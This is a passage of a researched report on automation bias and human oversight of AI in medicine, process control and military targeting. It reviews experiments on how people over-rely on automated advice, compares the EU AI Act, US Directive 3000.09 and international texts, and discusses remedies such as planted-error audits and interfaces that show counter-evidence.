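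The Defense One headline *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* (2026) overstates the study's findings, because the researchers did not compare cadets with and without particular training. Michael Horowitz, one of the researchers, told Defense One that the cadets' preparation was "probably not representative of the average military right now".

### Nurses and a misleading prediction

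An experiment with nursing students tested confident errors more directly, because the AI's output was a probability. Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025) describes how 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses remotely monitored simulated patients. Each participant assessed ten cases and rated their concern from 0 to 10. They could always see the patient's vital signs, laboratory results and basic details. In some cases they also saw the AI's estimate of the percentage chance that the patient would soon need emergency care, its annotations of the relevant data, or both.

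Accurate predictions improved participants' performance by 50% to 60%. When the AI was most wrong, performance fell by more than 100%. The university does not define the scale, but a fall of that size could mean participants became more worried about stable patients than about those in danger. The worst predictions were also the most confident, since predicting a 95% chance of an emergency for a stable patient is further from the truth than predicting a 60% chance.

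The annotations had very little effect on participants' concern, even when the annotated data did not support the prediction. The prediction appeared as a solid red bar, which Mike Rayo, one of the researchers, said "swept everything else away". A less prominent display might have done less harm. But these participants had the contradictory evidence in front of them, which suggests that an explanation will not necessarily help people find a mistake.

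An average score could hide this problem. If each accurate prediction improved performance by 55% and each badly wrong one reduced it by 100%, the AI would improve average performance as long as it was accurate more than about 65% of the time. A hospital that looked only at the average could approve software that made its staff much worse at assessing up to a third of patients. The researchers recommend testing people and software together on cases where the AI performs well, moderately and badly.

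The study's size makes it stronger evidence than most experiments of this kind, but nearly all the participants were students, and they rated their concern rather than deciding whether to send help. An experienced nurse who could speak to the patient or call a colleague might catch more errors.

### Checking a diagnosis against the raw data

Researchers at the Berlin Institute of Technology studied people who could check every recommendation an automated aid made. They used AutoCAMS, a simulation of a spacecraft cabin's life-support system. When something broke, the aid raised an alarm, diagnosed the fault and recommended a repair. The participants were engineering students, who had first learned to diagnose faults without the aid.

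The students could test a diagnosis by clicking on tank levels, flow rates and graphs, each of which then appeared for ten seconds. These readings were an independent check, but using them took effort. The students also had to record a reading once a minute and click on an icon whenever it appeared.

In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (2008), Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey warned all participants that the diagnostic aid could fail. For half, the aid also missed two of the ten faults during training. After each training session, the experimenter told participants how well they had detected the faults, so they knew what the aid had missed.

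In the main test, the aid worked correctly for nine faults and then failed to report the tenth. Of those who had only received the warning, 80% missed the fault, compared with 18% of those who had seen the aid miss faults in training. When the aid missed another fault later, the figures were 22% and 18%. The first group had apparently learned almost as much from one real failure as the second had from training.

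Then the aid gave a false diagnosis, and 74% of the participants followed it. The two groups did about equally badly, so learning that the aid could miss a fault had not made people more careful about its diagnoses. Bahner and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which participants who had seen false diagnoses in training checked later diagnoses more thoroughly, but were no more watchful when the aid was silent.

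This fits the first section's distinction between compliance with alarms and reliance on silence. People seem to learn to distrust a particular function rather than the whole machine. The analysis included only 23 participants, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but the difference at the first missed fault is unlikely to be due to chance.

A larger experiment in 2010 produced far fewer errors. In *Misuse of automation*, Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey tested 88 students using an aid that gave a false diagnosis at the end of each session. All the students had received the same warning to check the aid's diagnoses. Of those who had not seen the aid fail before, 20.4% followed the false diagnosis, compared with 4.5% of those who had seen it give one at the start of the session.

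The later participants may have done better than those in 2008 partly because they had to pass a test of manual diagnosis to take part. Even those who had not experienced a failure looked at 92% of the relevant readings, compared with about 60% for the 2008 participants. People who can diagnose a fault themselves are probably more willing to check and better able to understand what they find.

Five of the 11 people who followed the false diagnosis in 2010 had looked at every reading they needed to discover the mistake. Four of them seem to have looked without taking in what the readings meant, which leaves at most one who understood the contradiction and still trusted the aid. A computer log would show that all five had checked the diagnosis, so an organisation that audits only which screens its operators open would overestimate how many errors they can catch.

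The participants' trust fell sharply after a failure and recovered only partly while the aid worked correctly. No more than two hours passed between the early failure and the final one, so the experiment cannot show whether one training session would still protect an operator months later.

### Professional operators and teams

Most of these participants were students, but professionals also perform worse when automation is unreliable. Rovira and Parasuraman (2007), in *Effects of Imperfect Automation Support on Air Traffic Controller (ATCO) Performance*, tested air traffic controllers with a system that warned of conflicts between aircraft. With reliable warnings, the controllers detected conflicts better and sooner than they did manually. Their performance fell significantly when the warnings were imperfect, and there was weak evidence that missed conflicts did more harm than false alarms.

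People can do worse with a bad aid than with no aid. Aviation Today's *safety in avionics blindly following the computer* (2000) describes an experiment by Linda Skitka and colleagues in which 80 students used a basic flight simulator, half of them with an automated aid. The students with the aid responded far less often than those who relied only on their instruments.

Adding more people works poorly as a remedy if they all see the same wrong output. *Human-AI Teaming Under Deception* (Baker, Hinton and colleagues, 2025) tested people on a drone surveillance task in virtual reality, with poor light and an AI cue that was sometimes wrong. The researchers then combined the individual answers by computer to see how teams of up to eight would have voted.

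| | Correct AI cue | Wrong AI cue | All cues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average individual | Not reported separately | 43.5% right | 84.5% right |
| Majority of two people | 91.7% right | 46.5% right | 84.5% right |
| Majority of eight people | 99.0% right | 42.6% right | 89.4% right |

The larger team did better when the AI was right and worse when the AI was wrong. Judging from the figures, the AI's cue was right about five times in six, so relying on it usually helped. If each person was right 84.5% of the time and their errors were independent, a majority of eight would be right nearly 99% of the time. The actual figure was 89.4%, because a wrong cue misled many people at once.

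The participants' own confidence was not a reliable sign of who was right. When the cue was wrong, even people who were very sure of their answer were right only about 58% of the time. Giving more weight to confident people raised the accuracy of an eight-person team from 42.6% to 54.4%, which is still little better than chance.

Baker and colleagues did better by estimating confidence from brain activity recorded before each person answered. When the cue was wrong, a team vote weighted by these estimates was right 68.3% of the time. That is still a high error rate, and the best individuals were right 82.6% of the time without brain recordings. The teams were also simulated, so members could not discuss the evidence. Discussion might have corrected the error or persuaded the remaining doubters to accept it.

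### What training and experience of failure achieved

A warning alone had little effect in the AutoCAMS experiments. Seeing the aid fail helped much more, but only with the same kind of failure. Operators therefore need practice with both missed alarms and wrong recommendations. At FirstEnergy in 2003, for example, practice in rejecting bad advice would probably not have prepared the operators for alarms that had stopped working.

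*Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a 2010 review that Manzey co-wrote, concludes that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias, and that experts and teams are also prone to it. The AutoCAMS results are consistent with this if it is read narrowly, to mean that training cannot eliminate the bias. They show that the right training can greatly reduce it, but two of the 44 participants who had already seen a false diagnosis still followed another one.

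Such a reduction can determine whether human review is worthwhile. In the first section's example, where the system is right 90% of the time, review is worthwhile only if it catches more than half of the errors. Participants caught 26% of the false diagnoses in 2008. In 2010, they caught about 80% if they had not experienced a failure earlier and about 95% if they had. By the example's threshold, review would not have been worthwhile at the 2008 rate but would have been at both 2010 rates.

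People learn the right lesson from a failure only if they can tell which output was wrong. In *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback*, Parakh and Feigh (2026) studied 26 people playing a naval battle game. One AI recommended how many aircraft to use for defence, and another recommended how many to use for attack. Players made a decision every minute for up to seven minutes and then received a final score. After a bad result, they often blamed the wrong AI and changed decisions that had little to do with the failure.

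The AutoCAMS participants had a simpler problem because they used only one aid and received feedback on the faults they had missed. A military planner's situation is closer to that of the naval players, since a plan can fail long after several people and programs have contributed to it. In training for such work, participants should be told afterwards which recommendation was wrong, not only that the exercise ended badly.

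The automation's reliability may also matter. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more errors with automation that was always highly accurate than with automation whose accuracy varied. But Reichenbach and colleagues found no significant difference between participants who had seen five correct diagnoses and those who had seen 20. Fifteen more correct diagnoses may be too few to change people's habits, whereas an operator might experience months of reliable service.

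### What displayed uncertainty achieved

There is much less evidence on displayed uncertainty. The aircraft experiments used descriptions rather than scores, and these descriptions were unrelated to accuracy. In the nursing experiment, participants saw a percentage and gave it too much weight. None of these experiments compared a well-calibrated score with an overconfident one, which is the comparison a buyer of such a system would need.

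Parakh and Feigh showed confidence scores to half of their players. But they combined the two groups when they analysed how players responded to results, so we can't tell from that analysis whether the scores helped. The scores measured how strongly the software favoured an action, not the chance that the action would succeed, so poorly trained software could give a bad action a high score.

In *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) list a confident tone among the causes of excessive reliance on language models and say that displays of uncertainty can affect that reliance. In monitoring and control, a useful experiment would show operators the same recommendations with accurate, inflated or no confidence scores. It would also record how often they rejected correct advice, since a display that made them doubt everything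 would help them catch more errors but also lead them to reject good recommendations.

The table brings together the main results. The error rates are not directly comparable, because the tasks and the ways of counting errors differed.

| Study | Task | Participants | Errors or response to advice | Effect of confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horowitz and Kahn | Identifying aircraft | About 9,000 adults | Changed 23% of answers after right or wrong advice | "Well tested" label added 1.7 points for AI advice |
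| Kahn and colleagues | Identifying aircraft | 236 cadets and 702 members of the public | Followed wrong AI advice in 8.3% and 18.2% of trials | Label nearly doubled cadets' changes but barely affected the public |
| Ohio State University | Monitoring patients | 450 nursing students and 12 nurses | Performance fell by over 100% with the worst predictions | Percentage outweighed contradictory data |
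| Bahner and colleagues | Life support | 23 students | 80% missed the first unreported fault, or 18% after training with failures; 74% followed a false diagnosis | Not tested |
| Reichenbach and colleagues | Life support | 88 students | 20.4% followed a false diagnosis, or 4.5% after an earlier failure | Not tested |
| Baker and colleagues | Drone surveillance | Individuals, combined into teams of up to eight | 56.5% of individual answers wrong after a wrong cue | People who felt very sure were right about 58% of the time |
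| Parakh and Feigh | Naval battle game | 26 players | Often blamed the wrong adviser; no single error rate | Half saw scores, but the analysis combined the groups |

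## Laws that require a human overseer

Several laws and policies require a person to oversee AI in dangerous uses, but none clearly requires proof that the person catches mistakes. In the life-support experiments, some groups caught nearly every error and others missed most of them, but all the participants could have counted as human overseers. The table compares the main laws and policies.

| Text | Legal force | What it requires of overseers | Evidence that they catch errors |
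|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Binding, but not for military use | Ability to understand, override and stop the system; awareness of automation bias | Not explicitly required |
| US Directive 3000.09 | Binding within the US military | Training and "appropriate" judgement | Realistic weapon tests, but no minimum for operators |
| Political Declaration on military AI | Voluntary | Training to reduce automation bias | Not required |
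| Draft text from the Geneva talks | Not yet agreed | Judgement and control suited to the context; measures against automation bias | Not required |

### The EU AI Act

Article 14 of the AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, applies to systems that the Act classes as high-risk. Developers must design them so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, an overseer must be able to:

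- understand the system's abilities and limits, and watch for anomalies;
- remain aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- halt it safely with a stop button or something similar.

Laws rarely name automation bias, but awareness of it is a weak remedy, since a warning alone did little to help participants in the life-support experiments.

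Awareness also cannot make up for a lack of time, and a reviewer who knows all about automation bias may still have only 20 seconds to check each name. Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026) argue in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* that if Lavender's reviewers had too little time to verify its output, the resulting deaths were due to wrongful use of the software rather than automation bias.

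The Act's high-risk list includes AI used as a safety component in managing road traffic or critical digital infrastructure, or in supplying water, gas, heating or electricity. A model that detects dangerous faults on power lines would probably qualify, while a routine demand forecast probably would not. FirstEnergy's 2003 alarm program would fall outside the Act because it only followed rules that people had written. The Act also excludes AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, such as Lavender, Maven or Patriot.

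The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but amendments that year postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses on this list. Most systems on the market by then will be exempt unless their design changes significantly.

Article 14 does not require anyone to measure how many errors overseers catch. A regulator might infer that duty from the word "effectively" and from Article 9, which requires developers to test systems against metrics and thresholds chosen in advance. Organisations using the systems must appoint overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, but a company could argue that it had met this requirement by appointing a well-trained person who had never faced a wrong output.

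The article is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd. At least two competent people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for some police, border and asylum work. The second check helps less if both people tend to make the same mistakes. In Baker and colleagues' drone experiment, individuals were wrong 56.5% of the time after a wrong cue. At that rate, two fully independent reviewers would both be wrong 32% of the time, but adding a second reviewer who always made the same mistakes as the first would leave the error rate at 56.5%.

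### US Directive 3000.09

The U.S. Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), sets out American policy on autonomous weapons. Designers must make sure that the people in charge of a weapon can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" to its use. The Congressional Research Service (2026) quotes a 2018 government paper that calls "appropriate" a flexible term. According to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, the vagueness is deliberate because the right level of judgement depends on the circumstances. Allies use similar wording. According to the Australian Army's website The Cove, British policy requires "appropriate human oversight" and NATO's principles require "appropriate levels of judgment and care".

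Other parts of the directive are more concrete. An operator's display must make clear which actions the operator has to take and which the system will take. This rule addresses the mistake of the Patriot tactical director in 2003, who did not expect launchers to fire as soon as they were ready. The display must also show the system's status, but that rule did not prevent the USS *Gettysburg* incident in 2024, when the crew did not know that their IFF equipment was faulty.

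The directive comes closest to requiring evidence. Weapons must pass realistic tests against adversaries who adapt, and the armed services must certify that operators have had suitable training. A realistic test with an ordinary crew could show how many errors the crew catches. Officials must set minimum reliability thresholds for the autonomous functions, but the directive includes no equivalent for the operators.

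It also excludes systems that are not weapons, which probably leaves out most software that only describes or ranks targets, such as Maven. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, proposes treating the whole chain from detection to strike as a weapon system. Senior officials must normally approve autonomous weapons before development and again before use. Operator-supervised weapons that defend bases or ships against sudden or massed attacks are exempt from this approval but must still be tested. Patriot's automatic mode appears to fit the exemption when defending a base.

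On 5 June 2026 a presidential memorandum ordered an update to the directive within 90 days and a review every year after that. The deadline passed on 3 September, but no new version appears to be public. Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) reported in March that a Pentagon memo from January had "apparently removed" the requirement for human judgement. The Congressional Research Service later that month and Just Security in July still described the requirement as in force, so the January memo probably did not remove it.

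Senator Gallego (2026) asked the Pentagon how the new version would prevent friendly fire, including incidents caused by software that recommends targets. He doubted that 90 days was enough time for analysis, and warned that adversaries might trigger such incidents by manipulating hastily deployed systems.

The Pentagon can rewrite the directive without a vote in Congress, as the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) points out. A Senate committee's draft defence bill for 2027 would put "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. A House bill announced in July would forbid intentionally lethal strikes by autonomous or AI-enabled weapons without meaningful human oversight or a human decision-maker (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Beyer, Barrett, Jacobs Introduce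 Bipartisan Legislation Requiring Human Control Over Autonomous Weapons* (2026)). These provisions would make the overseer harder to remove, but they would not by themselves require anyone to test how well the overseer performs.

### The Political Declaration and the Geneva talks

The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in 2023, and more than 50 states have endorsed it. It is not legally binding, and it covers decision-support software as well as weapons. Under the declaration, endorsing states should train the people who use or approve military AI to understand its limits and to reduce the risk of automation bias. They should also test the systems rigorously, but the declaration does not mention testing whether the training works.

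States have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva under a UN convention on conventional weapons. Their draft text refers to "context-appropriate human judgement and control" and to measures that reduce automation bias in operators, but includes no test of whether those measures work. States agreed in 2013 to hold the talks, and Just Security attributes their slow progress partly to disagreement over how to define such weapons. The experts drafting the text must agree by consensus on elements of an instrument, which may or may not be binding, so a single state could block the language on automation bias.

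### Whether a last-minute check is worth having

Michael Santoro, a professor of management, argues in an article for the Modern War Institute at West Point that human overrides are least reliable where the stakes are highest. In his example, intelligence has linked a white van to a threat, and soldiers who see a white van have to judge it by its movements, timing and surroundings. Santoro argues that if those cues are systematic enough to guide a person, engineers can in principle build them into a model, and that otherwise the soldiers are relying on intuition under stress.

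Critics object that combat is too varied for a model to learn. Santoro replies that if a situation is too novel for a model trained on extensive data, one overloaded operator is unlikely to handle it better. He would have people decide at the design stage how to balance missed threats against wrongful attacks. During operations, instead of approving each attack, they would watch for signs that the whole system was failing.

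A simple formula shows what the design decision involves. If a wrongful attack has a cost *A* and a missed threat has a cost *B*, the system should attack only when the probability that the target is hostile exceeds:

*A* / (*A* + *B*)

Choosing the right threshold in advance does not help if the software is overconfident. If commanders consider a wrongful attack ten times as bad as a missed threat, the threshold for attacking is a 10/11 (about 0.91) probability that the target is hostile. Suppose that the software assigns a probability of 0.95 to each target in a group, but only 80% of them are hostile. It will attack them all. Counting a missed threat as a loss of 1, the average loss per target is 2 (0.2 × 10), compared with 0.8 (0.8 × 1) if it had held fire.

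Santoro's case is strongest when the operator has, in his words, "no more information than the system itself possesses". The Patriot crew that shot down the RAF Tornado was close to that position. The officers who rejected the false missile warnings of 1979 and 1980 faced even higher stakes, but they had several minutes and separate sensor data. Oversight is weaker when operators lack time and independent evidence, which is common in high-stakes combat but not inevitable.

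Monitoring the whole system also requires enough cases to reveal a pattern. Staff could measure errors in a list as long as Lavender's. But Patriot engaged only 11 targets in 30 days in 2003, and the loss of the Tornado was the first clear sign of trouble.

### Who takes the blame

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that the nearest human operator can take the blame for an automated system's failure, even if the operator had little control over what happened. In her analogy, this protects the system's reputation in the way that a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash.

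The Patriot case partly fits, because an Army board recommended reprimanding the tactical director for not stopping the interceptor, although tests before the war had shown that the system misclassified aircraft. Organisations can also discourage operators from disagreeing with the software. Jovchevski and colleagues note that some require operators to justify at length any departure from its recommendation. An operator who accepts the recommendation to avoid this extra work may still be blamed if it is wrong.

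Elish's argument is about responsibility, not how many errors operators catch, so it does not show that removing operators would make a system safer. Santoro suggests extending responsibility to the engineers who design a system and the officials who buy it, using the military's existing distinctions between mistakes, negligence and intentional wrongdoing. The AI Act also places its legal duties on developers and the organisations that use their systems, not on the individual overseer.

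Some kinds of accountability can improve operators' work. Jovchevski and colleagues cite research by Linda Skitka's team in which people made fewer errors of omission and commission if they knew beforehand that they would be held accountable for their accuracy or overall performance. Holding them accountable for a different part of the task did not help.

### The case for keeping an overseer

One moral argument for human oversight does not depend on error rates. Jovchevski and colleagues argue that respect for human life requires a person to exercise moral judgement over a decision to kill, because a machine cannot understand the value of a life. They think it is worse when a nominal overseer defers to the machine against the evidence than when an openly autonomous weapon makes the same error. Their argument therefore supports keeping an overseer only if that person actually judges each case.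 Aerospace America's *Human Judgment in the Age of Autonomous Warfare* gives accountability, compliance with the law and strategic stability as further reasons for Congress to require human oversight of lethal force.

The practical argument for an overseer is that a person with separate evidence may catch an error that the designers did not foresee. This matters more for trained software because, as Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) emphasises, its behaviour is hard to predict outside its training conditions. The group agrees with Santoro that supervision breaks down under realistic conditions, but it considers the weaknesses of AI an unacceptable risk in decisions to kill. They differ partly on whether good design can make software reliable in situations nobody has tested. The Hakuto-R crash is a reason to doubt that it can, since ispace's simulations left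 out the terrain that caused the crash.

### The hearing of 16 September 2026

The Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a body of the US House of Representatives that cannot pass legislation, held a hearing on military AI on 16 September 2026. Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, reports that witnesses warned that human approval may not ensure control over AI-enabled decisions, and that targeting may move faster than people can verify it.

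The Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) lists five witnesses:

- Amanda Klasing of Amnesty International USA
- Anna Mysyshyn of the Institute for Innovative Governance
- Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment, who had criticised the speed of the Iran campaign
- Deborah Brown of Human Rights Watch
- Joe Chapa, an ethics researcher at the University of Massachusetts Boston

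Brown's organisation, Human Rights Watch, had made a similar point to UN delegates in June. Its *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) argued that decision-support software can weaken the human judgement that the law of war relies on, and named automation bias as a danger.

No serving defence official or company representative was on the witness list. A Pentagon official had said that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. This does not contradict the witnesses, who were concerned about how much that human's approval achieves. Data on how often reviewers reject wrong targets would help answer that question, but the Pentagon does not appear to have published any.

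### Interfaces that ask for reasons or show counter-evidence

Jovchevski and colleagues distinguish weak automation bias, in which people do not look at the evidence against a recommendation, from strong automation bias, in which they look at it and follow the recommendation anyway. They discuss two ways to make operators stop and think. A "reflection machine" prompts operators with questions, such as what else could explain the data. A "defeater" gives a reason for doubt, either by challenging the data behind a recommendation or by showing evidence for a different answer. At Minab, a warning that the intelligence was old would have challenged the data, and a public listing for a school would have been evidence for a different answer.

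The researchers did not test either tool in an experiment. They cite studies in which explanations failed to stop people from accepting wrong suggestions, and sometimes made the problem worse. Counter-evidence might work better because it gives people reasons to doubt the output, but the nursing students who saw patient data that contradicted a prediction often followed the prediction anyway.

In the 2010 life-support experiment, nearly everyone who followed the false diagnosis had either not opened all the readings or not taken them in. If this is typical, a display that clearly shows where the readings contradict the diagnosis should help more people than a prompt to reconsider their trust in the machine.

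At 30 seconds per target, answering questions about 1,000 targets would take a little over eight hours of staff time. A headquarters could probably spare that, but an air-defence crew with one minute to decide would spend half of it answering. Jovchevski and colleagues accept that such tools need time for reflection, and suggest using them at earlier stages, such as mission planning. They acknowledge that too many warnings could overload operators and that compulsory questions could become a formality. They propose unpredictable follow-up questions to keep people thinking.

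### Making a judgement before seeing the machine's

Another remedy is to have people record their own answer before they see the AI's. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested this and other ways of making people think before accepting AI advice, with 199 participants. Together, the methods reduced reliance on wrong advice more than simple explanations did. But participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced this reliance most, which suggests that users would press for their removal.

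*Who Goes First?* (2022), by Fogliato and colleagues, found that veterinary radiologists who recorded a provisional answer were less likely to agree with the AI afterwards, whether it was right or wrong. When they disagreed with it, they were also less likely to ask for a colleague's opinion. Committing to an answer may therefore have a further drawback, which is that it replaces some automation bias with overconfidence in one's own judgement.

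Requiring staff to write their own plans first can also cancel the software's speed advantage. In the DASH 3 exercise, staff took about 19 minutes to write plans and the software took less than one, so the combined process would take about 20 minutes. Requiring this for a random 5% of problems would raise the average to only about two minutes. It would keep staff in practice and provide an independent comparison, but it would not protect against errors in the other 95%.

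### Testing people and software together

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies and concluded that people generally cannot do what such policies expect of them. He proposed requiring agencies to support their plans for human oversight with empirical evidence before adopting an algorithm. The four legal texts lack such a requirement.

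The test can be small. If reviewers catch 14 errors out of 14, a tester can conclude with 95% confidence that they catch more than 80%. If they miss one, they need to catch 21 out of 22 to support the same conclusion. But if the software is wrong only 3% of the time, reviewers would have to check about 470 outputs to encounter 14 natural errors, which would take 23 hours at three minutes each. Testers can shorten this to three and a half hours by mixing 14 deliberate errors with 56 correct outputs. They also need the correct outputs to measure how often reviewers reject good advice.

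A short test like this can make reviewers look better than they are, because people find common errors more easily than rare ones. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner found that participants missed 7% of targets when targets appeared in half of the images, but 30% when they appeared in only 1%. A test with one error in every five outputs is therefore best for identifying clearly inadequate reviewers, and passing it does not prove that a reviewer would catch rare errors during a long shift.

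### Planting errors in everyday work

Planting occasional errors in normal work gives a more realistic measure. Airports already do this by inserting images of weapons into X-ray scans of real bags and telling the screeners afterwards what they missed. Wolfe's team later found that short bursts of practice with frequent targets reduced the number of rare targets people missed, which supports giving this feedback.

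Adding 20 planted errors to 1,000 outputs increases the reviewers' work by only 2%, or one hour if each output takes three minutes to review. The errors should include missing alarms as well as false ones, because people who learn to distrust alarms may still rely on the absence of an alarm, or the reverse.

In an audit involving weapons, a planted target might reach a live system, as NORAD's simulated attack did in 1979. The audit would need a separate mechanism to stop every planted target before anyone could fire at it. For air-defence crews, a simulator is probably the only safe place for such tests.

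### When pressure removes the checks

These remedies all slow people down, so commanders may remove them when they most want speed. Israel reportedly reduced the human intelligence it required for a Lavender target from two reports to one when the war began. The Pentagon had cut most of its civilian-harm staff before the Minab strike. The presidential memorandum of June 2026 called for removing "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", and an extra minute of review could be seen as one.

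Checks can also be too slow. After the second Patriot shootdown, the Air Force required specific permission to fire, which made the system almost useless against ballistic missiles. Crews are tempted to bypass a check that takes longer than the threat allows, so designers need to fit checks to the time available.

Directive 3000.09 requires the Pentagon to reapprove any autonomous weapon subject to senior review if its algorithms, missions or operating environment change substantially. To protect useful checks, governments could treat large cuts in review time the same way. Commanders who wanted to cut a review from three minutes to 20 seconds would first have to test how many errors reviewers still caught. In an emergency they could still make the cut, but they would have to accept responsibility in writing for the measured increase in errors.
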